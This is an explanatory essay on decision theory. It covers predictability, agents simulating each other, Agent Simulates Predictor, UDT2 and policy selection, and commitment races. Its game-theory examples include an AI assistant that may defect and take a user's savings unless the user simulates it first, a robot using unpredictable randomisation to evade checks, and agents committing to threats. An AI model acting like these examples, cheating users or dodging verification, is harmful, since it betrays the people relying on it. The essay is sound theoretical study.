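The two women make the same choice and get different outcomes, so this isn't a decision-determined problem. When 10% of travellers pay, the driver leaves the unreadable woman behind whatever she would do in the city, so no decision theory could get her a better outcome. She does worse than someone with a simpler rule for keeping promises, but no worse than a CDT agent. The driver leaves the CDT agent behind too, either because he foresees the refusal or because he can't read the agent.

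Being unreadable doesn't hurt a traveller if enough other travellers pay. When 30% of travellers pay, the driver expects to make $10 by picking up someone he can't read, so he stops. An unreadable traveller who refuses to pay then does best of all. A timeless traveller in her position also has a reason to refuse, since the driver's guess doesn't depend on her in particular. However, the 30% may consist largely of people who reason as she does. If they all decide not to pay, the rate falls and the driver stops for none of them.

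The rate can also fall because other travellers become easier to read. Suppose that 30 of every 100 unreadable travellers would pay, and that 20 of those 30 find a way to prove it. Of the 80 the driver still can't read, only 10, or 12.5%, would pay, so he stops picking up anyone in that group. Those 10 would still pay, but they lose their lift because the other 20 are no longer in the group.

### Partly readable agents

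Most people are what the philosopher David Gauthier called "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Yudkowsky likes to imagine the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny movements of the face.

Suppose that 10% of travellers pay and that the driver judges a face correctly with probability a, whether or not its owner would pay. Among travellers who look honest to him, the share who would pay is

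0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This share exceeds the 20% he needs only if a is above about 69%. At 65% accuracy, an honest look raises the chance of payment from 10% to about 17%. That is still below 20%, so he drives on, as he would have without looking.

This limits what follows from Yudkowsky's remark that the case against CDT holds if the agent shows even the faintest blush. His argument requires the driver to treat the traveller differently depending on her disposition, but a driver can detect dispositions slightly and still treat everyone alike. If the traveller knows that this particular driver is coming, and that he reads faces with 65% accuracy, her willingness to pay makes no difference to whether he stops. If she doesn't know who is coming, Yudkowsky's point largely holds. A driver whose costs are only $15 would stop for a traveller with a 17% chance of paying, so even if drivers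 can read her only slightly, being willing to pay improves her chances of a ride across the range of drivers she might meet.

When drivers do act on what they see, a traveller must still work out whether being willing to pay is better for her. Suppose the driver stops only for people who look honest to him, and he judges them correctly with probability a. If the lift is worth L to the traveller, her expected value is a × (L − $100) if she is willing to pay $100 and (1 − a) × L if she isn't. If her life is at stake and L is $1,000,000, willingness is better as soon as a exceeds 50.0025%. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy and wants $1,000. With the same L, travellers who would pay that driver average $989,010, while those who would refuse average $10,000.

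If the lift only saves the traveller a $150 taxi fare, being willing to pay the driver $100 is better only when the driver's accuracy, a, exceeds 75%. If the driver is right 72% of the time, travellers who would pay gain $36 on average, and those who would refuse gain $42. A timeless traveller who knows these figures plans to refuse, as a CDT traveller does.

### Choosing to be readable

Whether unreadable agents count against the timeless theories depends on whether those agents could have made themselves readable. Suppose the woman whom the driver couldn't follow could have explained herself more simply, or adopted a plain rule for this one promise. By doing so, she would have gained $999,900, less the value of her effort. A timeless theory can treat being readable as another option and recommend it when the gain outweighs the effort. The outcome then depends only on whether she chooses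 to make herself readable and whether she chooses to pay, so the problem is back in the class these theories were built for.

An agent can make itself predictable without simplifying all its thinking. A computer program could use a short routine that anyone can check to handle a single agreement, then return to its usual methods. But others may also search the routine for mistakes they can exploit.

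Being readable helps an agent only if the signs others read are hard to fake. Yudkowsky notes that if the traveller had complete control of her body language, a wise driver would give it little weight. Likewise, if people could make themselves falsely believe that they would pay, a wise driver would look for some other way to predict them. The traveller therefore needs a sign that she couldn't have given if she had been planning to refuse.

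A CDT traveller gains nothing from becoming readable by itself, because it would reveal that he will refuse to pay. He would first have to bind himself to pay and then prove that he had done so. The chance to become readable therefore helps timeless agents more than CDT agents when the simulator wants to be sure of a costly choice, such as paying a debt.

The loss is real if the agent can't change what makes her hard to forecast. For example, her decision procedure may be too long for anyone to run in the time available, and she may be unable to shorten it. A simulator that eliminates everyone it can't forecast will then eliminate her, whatever else she decides. If it can forecast a CDT agent, that agent will survive, which gives Leong the kind of case he needs.

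A timeless agent may be harder to forecast, because her choice depends on more of her beliefs. To forecast whether an FDT agent will pay in the blackmail case, the blackmailer has to know how accurate she thinks the blackmailer is, whereas a CDT agent pays regardless. But a simulator might find a CDT agent harder to forecast if it tested people on the problem in which Death comes looking for someone in Damascus. An FDT agent stays there, while a CDT agent who follows Joyce's procedure ends up almost evenly divided between staying and fleeing.

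### Paying to simulate someone

The simulators so far have made their forecasts for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In its main example, a company called Bobble offers Alice an AI assistant to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts Bobble and the assistant cooperates, each side makes $25,000. If the assistant defects, it takes her savings and the profit, so she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she walks out.

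Bobble now shares some of the assistant's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and see what it will do. The assistant either can't tell whether it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if Alice were sure of finding a cooperative assistant, she would save the $7,000 and trust Bobble blindly, and Bobble would then do better to defect.

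The game has an equilibrium between these extremes, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone:

1. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Defecting succeeds only when she trusts blindly, so it earns Bobble 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.
2. Bobble defects with probability 7%. Trusting blindly therefore exposes Alice to an expected loss of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, which is exactly what the simulation costs.
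3. Alice averages 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble averages $25,000.

Alice and Bobble both do better than they did without simulation, although the outcome in which Alice walks out is still an equilibrium. If the price of simulation falls to $2,000, Bobble's rate of defection falls to 2%, but Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

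Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of "generalised trust games", provided the payoffs contain no special ties. In these games, both players would gain if the player who can be simulated could credibly commit to an action. Being predictable helps that player because only a lack of trust was preventing cooperation.

In other games, simulation helps one player at the other's expense. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. The paper also gives a "commitment game" in which the simulator would rather not have the ability to simulate. The simulator chooses a row, the other player chooses a column, and each cell lists the simulator's payoff first:

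| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the simulator chooses Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the column player knows that the simulator will simulate its choice before moving, it does better with Right, because the simulator will respond with Up. The column player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1, minus the cost of simulating. When that cost is small but positive, the game has an equilibrium close to this result as well as the original one.

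Simulation can also hurt both players if they can cooperate only when the simulated player keeps something private. In some games, the best outcome requires that simulating reduce the simulator's payoff, but not by so much that no one would do it. Being easier to simulate is therefore not always an advantage, even without considering randomization.

### A coin the simulator can't predict

The results change if the simulated player can randomise in a way the simulator can't foresee. The simulator then learns the probability of each action but not which action will occur. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) calls this mixed-strategy simulation.

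In their version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, they each make $20,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. She can analyse the robot for $2,000. When the analysis reveals exactly what the robot will do, the earlier reasoning applies. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bob's robot defects 2% of the time, Alice averages $17,600 and Bob averages $20,000.

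Now give the robot a coin that Alice can't predict. The cooperation breaks down as follows:

1. Bob considers sending a robot that always cooperates. He realises that one that cooperates 99% of the time would do better for him, since Alice would still trust it after analysing it.
2. He keeps lowering the rate. At 85%, Alice's expected profit from trusting is 0.85 × $20,000 − 0.15 × $100,000 = $2,000, which just covers the analysis.
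3. He can go lower still. Once she has paid for the analysis, she can't get the $2,000 back, so she will trust any robot that gives her a positive expected profit from then on. The rate can fall to 5/6, or about 83.3%.
4. At that rate she no longer recovers the cost of the analysis, so she doesn't buy it. She has to trust Bob blindly or walk out, and she walks out.

The coin leaves both players with nothing, even though Bob controls it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting. Bob would therefore be better off with a robot that has no coin, as long as Alice could verify this. He might also make the robot easier to analyse or pay part of the cost of the analysis. He couldn't sensibly pay all of it, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless job and keep some of the money.

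Simulation helps again if Alice can choose to trust Bob only partially, by keeping the business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. Under partial trust, each makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. The robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. Bob now has a reason to keep the cooperation rate at or above 75/85, or about 88.2%, because below that rate Alice prefers partial trust, which is worth less to him.

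In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects, and Alice either analyses the robot or partially trusts it without looking. When analysis costs $2,000, he sends the defecting robot 8% of the time, and she analyses about 31% of the time. She averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200. The paper also describes games that combine trust with a need to coordinate, in which learning only the odds is still useful. If the simulated player needs privacy, learning only the odds can even be better for both sides than learning the exact action. But there is probably no simple test for whether simulation will help in an arbitrary game, because the question is NP-hard, meaning no known method answers it efficiently in every case.

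All these equilibria assume that each player takes the other's strategy as given, much as a CDT agent would. A timeless Bob would act differently if Alice could forecast which robot he was going to send. Suppose she makes her forecast and decides whether to trust him, and he then chooses a robot. A CDT Bob sends one that always defects, since her decision is already fixed. She foresees this and walks out. A timeless Bob sends one that cooperates slightly more than 5/6 of the time. She trusts him because she expects a small profit, and he averages about $33,000. He can keep using the coin because she can forecast how often it will make the robot defect.

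### Simulations inside simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have two AI agents watch a simulation of their own prisoner's dilemma before they choose. A single simulation doesn't lead them to cooperate. If the simulated agents see no simulation of their own, an agent who sees one knows that she is real and that the other agent won't see what she is about to do, so she defects.

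The paper solves this by giving the simulated agents the same device, the agents in their simulations another, and so on. Each time a device tries to start a simulation, it has a small chance of failing, say 1%, which prevents an endless chain. However many simulations an agent has watched, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and her chance of being real is 1%.

This example uses the prison sentences from Schwarz's twin case: one year each if both players stay silent, five each if both confess, and none for a player who confesses alone. Suppose both players stay silent unless they have seen someone confess in a simulation. A player who confesses anyway avoids a year in prison if she is real. If she is in a simulation, the real players see her confess and both confess too, which adds four years to the real sentence. If she has a 1% chance of being real, confessing saves her 0.01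 years on average but adds 3.96, so she stays silent.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the set-up is strategically equivalent to endlessly repeating the original game. The chance that the device will run another simulation replaces the chance that the players will meet again. The set-up therefore also has the drawbacks of repeated games. A player can force the other into an unfair arrangement by threatening to confess, such as one that lets her confess alone whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

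In games with nested simulations, a CDT agent can cooperate and gain from being predictable without giving up CDT for a timeless theory. If she might be in a simulation, she has an ordinary causal reason to stay silent, because real players may be watching her and will respond to what they see. By contrast, when two similar agents cooperate without observing each other, each has to treat her own choice as settling or revealing the other's, as one-boxers do.

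### Death in Damascus and the value of a coin

Being predictable is a disadvantage when the predictor wants to harm the agent. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with probability one third. An opponent who can foresee its exact move beats it every time, but knowing only the odds gives no advantage.

In Death in Damascus, only the truly random coin gives the agent any chance of escape, because Death can foresee that she will buy it but not how it will land. *Cheating Death in Damascus* credits the coin to a 2014 case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. With survival worth $1,000,000 and the journey to Aleppo costing $1,000, buying the coin for $1 is worth

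½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

compared with staying in Damascus, since she has an even chance of escaping and of having to pay for the journey. A timeless agent buys it. Tossing an imaginary coin in her head wouldn't do, because the result would still depend on a process that Death can model.

A CDT agent turns the coin down whatever she believes about where Death is. She treats his location as fixed, so she values tossing the coin at the average of staying and fleeing, minus $1. An average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so she always thinks she would do better to go straight to whichever city looks safer. With lower stakes, where survival is worth $1,000 and travel is free, *Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates that she values the coin at $499 and the better city at $500 or more.

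The timeless agent's escape depends on Death having no rule like the one in Nozick's footnote. If he sent an assistant to the other city whenever he foresaw a coin toss, the coin would be useless, though she might still be able to choose where he finds her. In another case from the same paper, the agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Survival is again worth $1,000. A CDT agent calculates that, wherever Death is, either city would be better for her than the mountain, so she goes to a city, dies and gets nothing. An FDT agent expects to die wherever she goes, so she climbs the mountain and comes out $500 ahead.

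An agent who can choose afresh in each situation will use a coin when she meets Death and put it away when she meets the driver. The two situations conflict only if she can't convince the driver that the coin will stay in her pocket. Suppose that drivers refuse to pick up anyone who owns a coin. Owning one then gains her about $500,000 each time she meets Death and costs her about $1,000,000 each time she needs a lift out of the desert. She should own one only if she expects to meet Death more than twice as often as she needs a lift.

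## When the agent can out-compute its predictor

The driver abandoned the unreadable traveller because he couldn't predict what she would do. An agent can also lose when the predictor is right about it, if it can compute more than the predictor can. Gary Drescher, who contributed to early work on timeless theories on LessWrong and a private mailing list, devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which this happens. Vladimir Slepnev wrote it up in 2011 under the name Agent Simulates Predictor.

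### Agent Simulates Predictor

The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor doesn't run a detailed model of the agent. She knows that it follows UDT and how much computing power it has, and she works out the rest by general reasoning. The agent has enough power to simulate her completely.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a LessWrong post by the user orthonormal, quotes Drescher's explanation of what goes wrong:

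1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether she has filled box B.
2. It now gives one of the two answers a probability of 1. That probability stays at 1 whatever the agent supposes about its own choice, so it stops regarding the contents of the box as dependent on that choice.
3. Taking both boxes now looks better by $1,000, whatever the simulation showed, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can follow these steps without running the agent, just as a reader can. She concludes that it will take both boxes, and she leaves box B empty.
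5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

An agent gets $1,000,000 if it always takes only box B and the predictor can see that it does. A UDT agent with too little computing power to simulate the predictor also gets $1,000,000, provided it still recognises that her forecast depends on how it decides. Having enough power to simulate her therefore costs a UDT agent $999,000.

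A CDT agent also gets $1,000 here, so the UDT agent does no worse than it would have by following CDT. This isn't yet the kind of loss Leong needs, but it shows that a UDT agent can miss the gain that was supposed to justify leaving CDT.

The failure is surprising because a UDT agent would take only box B even if it could see the million inside. But under UDT, the agent sets aside only what it observes and may still use anything it can calculate, including the predictor's forecast.

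One commenter thought there was nothing to explain, because nothing about the predictor depends on the agent's decision. On this view, she might as well be a rock, and the story just stipulates that the agent meets a rock with an empty box. But the box is empty because of how the agent reasons, and an agent that reasoned differently would have found it full.

### Longer proofs and stronger axioms

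orthonormal's post shows that superior reasoning doesn't always hurt the agent. It distinguishes between being able to search through longer proofs and starting from stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic. The stronger ones are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths.

The post uses the proof-searching version of UDT, which takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that whatever the predictor proves about it is true. It can also prove that if it takes only box B, the predictor will find a proof of this, because Peano arithmetic can check the agent's whole calculation line by line. Box B is therefore full exactly when the agent takes only box B. The agent can't prove that any action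 pays $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking only box B pays $1,000,000, so it does that and gets the $1,000,000.

Now suppose the predictor uses ZFC with a limit on the length of her proofs, while the agent uses Peano arithmetic without that limit. The agent can't prove that her axioms are reliable, but it can retrace her entire search. If she has filled the box, it can prove that taking both pays $1,001,000, so it takes both. If she hasn't, the best payoff it can prove is the $1,000 from taking both, so it still takes both. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so she leaves the box empty.

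The winning agent relies on a general proof that the predictor predicts correctly, while the losing agent reruns the predictor's work. A commenter noted that the losing agent can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so one might say the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that this agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing and never proves that it would pay $1,000,000.

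### Dai's bargaining game

A bargaining game that doesn't involve boxes shows the same weakness. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, but Wei Dai has said that, as far as he knows, he thought of it first.

In their account, which *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces, a human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate him. He doesn't really understand UDT, but he has heard that its followers are excellent predictors. If he writes m, the agent's best answer is 10 − m, so he will receive m. He doesn't write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and so would have no reason to write 0. If he writes 9, the agent gets $1 by writing 1 and nothing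 by writing anything else. So he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets only $1 even though it is the better predictor.

The human benefits from being unable to simulate the agent. One commenter compared the human to a player who shows everyone his number and then leaves the room, so the other player can only adapt to it.

The agent's forecasts needn't be perfect for this to happen. The LessWrong user Gram_Stone, who posted the account, also considers a smaller game with numbers from 0 to 3. The agent foresees the human's number with probability p and writes the number that would bring the total to 3 if its forecast is right. If the human writes 1, he gets $1 either way. If he writes 2, he gets $2 when the agent foresees it and nothing when the agent expects 1. Writing 2 therefore earns him $2p on average, which is more than $1 when p is greater than 1/2.

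Other commenters compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. One commenter objected that the rock doesn't really win, because it has nothing to lose. The human in Dai's game has something to lose, but he has the rock's advantage because the agent treats his number as fixed.

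A CDT agent who foresaw the 9 would also write 1. But people expect more of updateless agents in bargaining. According to an Alignment Forum page, they refuse bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A proposer who foresees that the agent will refuse low offers has a reason to offer more. The UDT agent in Dai's game could likewise adopt a policy of never leaving room for a 9. It accepts the dollar because it works out the human's number before settling on a policy.

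Such a policy doesn't require the agent to refuse every time. Suppose it answers a 9 with a 1 only 55% of the time and otherwise writes 5, which leaves both players with nothing. Writing 9 then earns the human an average of 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than the $5 he can get by writing 5. If he understands this, he writes 5 and they each get $5. If he doesn't and writes 9, the agent averages $0.55 instead of the $1 it would have earned by giving in.

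### Deciding before calculating

Slepnev attributed the problem to the existing versions of UDT having no concept of "stop thinking". Dai had already proposed a remedy in a January 2011 email, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his example, two UDT agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. Agent A has to decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more time. While working out the consequences of its options, B is likely to prove what A does simply by simulating A. B then regards A's move as fixed and defects. Dai called this "unintentional simulation", because B would have been better off not doing it.

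Dai suggested that A should replace itself with a program, K, that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a certain time. B may still simulate A, but it learns that A will defect unless B also turns into K. B therefore turns into K, and both cooperate.

To allow for such moves, UDT2 changes UDT in two ways. The agent chooses among programs it could become, rather than only among outputs or policies, and it accounts for the time it spends thinking before it changes. In Dai's sketch, the agent interrupts its calculations at regular intervals to consider what would happen if it became each program now. It can always keep thinking and check again later. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent could become a simple one-boxing program before it worked out what the predictor had done.

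Dai thought UDT2 solved Drescher's problem, but he left out the details and never made the theory precise. When he reposted the email, he said he was no longer very happy with the idea.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives a precise version of a similar idea. Its agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. If the agent has time to run the inductor to stage n, it first runs it to a much earlier stage, f(n). It uses the rough probabilities from that stage to choose a policy for using the better ones it will have at stage n. It then runs the inductor to stage n and follows the policy. For example, f(n) could be the base-2 logarithm of n, which is about 30 when n is a billion.

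Suppose the predictor can compute as far as a stage between f(n) and n. She can't follow all of the agent's later calculations, but she can work out which policy it chose. When the agent chose its policy, it didn't yet know what she would do, so it expected to earn the most by being a predictable one-boxer. Later it calculates that box B is full, but it still takes only that box because it follows the policy.

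The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses her forecast. If she fills box B whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent should take one box just over 95% of the time, which earns almost $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $1,000,050 on average. If she instead puts in an amount proportional to her confidence in one-boxing, the agent should always take one box, because each percentage point of confidence she loses costs the agent $10,000, while an extra 1% chance of taking box A is worth only $10.

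Researchers describe such an agent as deciding early in logical time, which they measure by how much computation has been done, not by the clock. An agent is logically updateless if it sets aside both what it observes and what it could calculate when choosing a policy. One reply to Leong's post used this idea to answer his worry about predictability, arguing that a logically updateless agent will, whenever it benefits from doing so, commit to a policy early enough for a predictor with little computing power to know which one it will follow.

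### What the agent gives up

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty hack" because it works only if f is chosen well. Weaker predictors can predict an agent that chooses its policy earlier, but the agent also knows less when it chooses.

He illustrates the trade-off with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. If the agent can already work out the digit when it chooses its policy, it won't choose to pay. An agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to find has to choose its policy earlier, when its other beliefs are still so poor that it takes much crazier possibilities seriously.

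Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise the problems. In a later comment on the same post, Martín Soto argued that no general rule can identify the right moment to choose. The agent has to wait until it has the information it needs, but choose before it gets information it would be better off ignoring. It can't tell the two kinds apart unless it has already thought about the matter at length or happens to have started with the right beliefs.

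Choosing a policy as early as possible is sometimes still too late. Demski imagines an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers. The agent finds planting flowers a chore, but would rather do it than never have existed. If it chooses a policy before it can tell whether it exists, it decides to plant them. But if its creator built the belief that it exists into its starting beliefs, the agent already takes its existence as given when it first considers the question, so it sees no reason to plant them.

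An early choice can also be too easy to foresee. In a problem Dai proposed in 2010, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has used 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and whatever shortcuts he could find, to predict which box the agent will take, and has put $1,000,000 in each of the others. The agent has 10⁵⁰ more steps than Omega had but can't see his program. If the agent settles on a box early by a simple rule, Omega foresees this and the agent gets nothing. If Omega can do no better than guess, the agent gets $999,999 on average.

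Dai paired this with a problem that rewards deciding early. Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills box B only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ free steps, but if it uses them all before deciding, box B will be empty. An agent that always decides early, or always decides late, will therefore fail in one of Dai's two problems.

Policy selection also runs into trouble for reasons that have nothing to do with weak predictors. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. Like many learning systems, it occasionally tries an action at random to find out what happens. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of these experiments, and the agent then gets 0. It would be safe to cross on purpose, but Demski sketches a proof that the agent will learn not to:

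1. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to a payoff of 0. It would then never cross on purpose.
2. If it crossed anyway, it would have to be experimenting, so the troll would blow up the bridge and the payoff would indeed be 0.
3. The agent has now shown that if it can prove the statement "crossing leads to 0", the statement is true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can show this about a statement can prove the statement itself.
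4. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and it stays put for a payoff of 5.

Choosing a policy earlier only delays when the agent finds this proof. Demski had not checked every step, and the researcher Paul Christiano said in a comment that he didn't believe the argument.

The agent also can't easily reconsider a policy it chose while it knew very little. The policy may include looking for better policies, but Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without disowning its earlier choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when agents keep their properties over time, for several versions of UDT.

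### Commitment races

In Dai's game, an agent that commits to writing 9 before its opponent has worked anything out gets $9 if the opponent foresees this and adapts. If both players commit to 9, the total is 18 and neither gets anything. A CDT agent that foresees its opponent's commitment to 9 writes 1 and gets $1. A timeless agent can earn less than a CDT agent in this game because it chooses its number too early to take its opponent's into account.

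Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will be tempted to commit too soon. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two such agents meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does. As in Demski's work, an agent is "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which commitment comes earlier in time.

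A simple model of Dai's game shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose that a share x of the players commit to 9, while the others wait and respond. A player who waits writes 1 against a committed opponent, and two players who both wait write 5 each. The average payoffs are then:

- Committing: 9 × (1 − x).
- Waiting: 1 × x + 5 × (1 − x).

Committing pays more until 80% of the players have committed. At that point, committed and uncommitted players both average $1.80, though everyone would have had $5 if nobody had committed.

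Agents can ruin each other without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different formulas for a fair division and so disagree slightly about what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war. The same could happen in Dai's game if one player insisted on an equal split and the other insisted on $6 because she believed she deserved it. Their demands would add up to $11, so they would lose the whole $10 over a $1 disagreement.

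Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early makes agents commit before they are wise enough to do it well. This is his answer to the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the problem and choose better commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat. He also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't actually commit himself to anything.

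CDT agents can get caught in these races too, since a visible commitment can cause others to give way. But a CDT agent gains nothing by committing itself to influence someone who has already examined it, so it has fewer reasons to hurry. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments all at once. Demski took a similar view in 2019, describing a UDT agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game. He thought two UDT agents would compete to make the least informed decision.

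*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post of April 2025, argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. A later commitment is just as good if the agent makes it before simulating the other side and before using so much computation that the other side can no longer simulate the agent. Each agent could therefore think carefully about what would be fair, without simulating its opponent, and then commit to a moderate demand.

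Demands may still overlap, so the post proposes a limited form of punishment. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, then another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. If both end up with s percent, then s = 49 − ½ × (51 − s), which gives s = 47. The 2% overlap therefore wastes 6% of the pie, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would waste all of it.

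The same rule gives much worse results when the demands are further apart. If each agent commits to taking 60%, each ends up with 20%. If each commits to taking two thirds, neither gets anything. The proposal therefore depends on the agents having similar ideas of fairness, which Kokotajlo's two agents lacked.

Within days of the 2025 post, its author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument that nobody needs to hurry. An agent might do better to make an exception and give in to opponents who committed to an extreme demand without foreseeing that it would. Giving in gets the agent something instead of nothing, and it can't encourage these opponents, because they didn't know the agent would do it. But if agents reason this way, whoever commits rashly and in ignorance wins again. A commenter thought that refusing could still discourage such opponents, because people who try to exploit others'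 reactions eventually find that those reactions change. The author now claims only that limited punishment can keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### The dispute over fairness

LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, an index of posts about the problem, includes one in which Leong asks whether the problem is fair. He doubts that Drescher's version can be defended in the same way as Newcomb's problem usually is, on the grounds that the predictor responds only to what the agent decides. The predictor can reliably forecast only an agent whose algorithm is simple enough for her, so the payoff depends on how the agent decides as well as on what it decides.

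But an agent could win Drescher's problem, unlike the Alphabetical Box, by weighing consequences, including those of thinking longer. A commenter in an earlier discussion drew the same contrast and found Drescher's problem more reasonable.

Slepnev agreed with Leong that the problem didn't seem fair in spirit. It doesn't fit any of his three classes, since a game tree, for instance, can't represent how long a player takes to think. He had no fair class for ordinary programs, which do take time to run, and regarded finding one as an open question.

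Another commenter thought the problem looks fair if we picture a long series of instances. In each one, the predictor knows what happened in all the earlier ones, perhaps because she has enough computing power to simulate them. She uses a logical inductor to forecast what the agent will do. If the agent follows a consistent policy, she eventually learns it, whatever the agent's program looks like, and the payoff then depends only on the policy. The commenter pointed to asymptotic decision theory, which judges an agent by how it does over such a series.

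If the instances really take place one after another, this makes the problem fair by making it easier. Suppose the predictor forecasts each choice from the one before. Taking only box B then costs the agent $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the next box, so the agent will do it if the next round gets more than 0.1% of the weight of this one. A CDT agent has the same incentive, but as in the repeated Newcomb's problem, the incentive disappears once the agent knows which round is the last.

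If the earlier instances are only simpler problems that the predictor works through for practice, the agent's choice today doesn't affect them, and a CDT agent has no reason to take one box. This version is closer to what Drescher had in mind. But the result depends on which simpler problems are included, and Demski objects that the selection is arbitrary. He also thought that asymptotic decision theory had to handle games between several agents very badly to get Drescher's problem right.

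Dai asked why anyone would want to define fairness to exclude Drescher's problem. He thought that a problem was fair if it captured something about the real world, and that this one captured something about bargaining. He also thought it might be possible to solve it without doing worse on other problems. Leong replied that his intuition was the opposite, and that an agent that did well on problems like this one would do badly on others.

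Dai replied that if one theory does well only on problems like Drescher's and another does well only on the rest, a theory that does well on both ought to exist. An agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the appropriate theory. Leong said he had since drafted something similar, which allowed some payoffs that depend on an agent's internal workings to count as fair. He still thought defining fair classes was useful, because it had led to CDT and then to TDT.

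Dai's argument works if the agent can tell the problems apart quickly. For example, an agent that should decide early when there are two boxes and stay unpredictable when there are a million can count the boxes. The argument fails if telling the problems apart takes more computation than the predictor can follow. Suppose some predictors are genuine and others are frauds who fill box B by tossing a coin, and that the agent needs a very long calculation to tell them apart. If a genuine predictor can't foresee the result, she leaves the box empty for any agent that waits for it. The agent can instead commit to taking one box without checking. Compared with waiting, it then gives up $1,000 each time it meets a fraud, as Leong's intuition suggests, and gains at least $999,000 each time it meets a genuine predictor.

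## When predictors err more on some agents than on others

Drescher's predictor is right about the agent she examines, but most real predictors make mistakes. Leong thinks an agent is at least a few orders of magnitude more likely to meet an imperfect predictor than a perfect one. A problem with an imperfect predictor falls outside the class that the timeless theories were built for only if the predictor errs more often on some agents than on others who make the same choice.

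### Errors that fall equally on everyone

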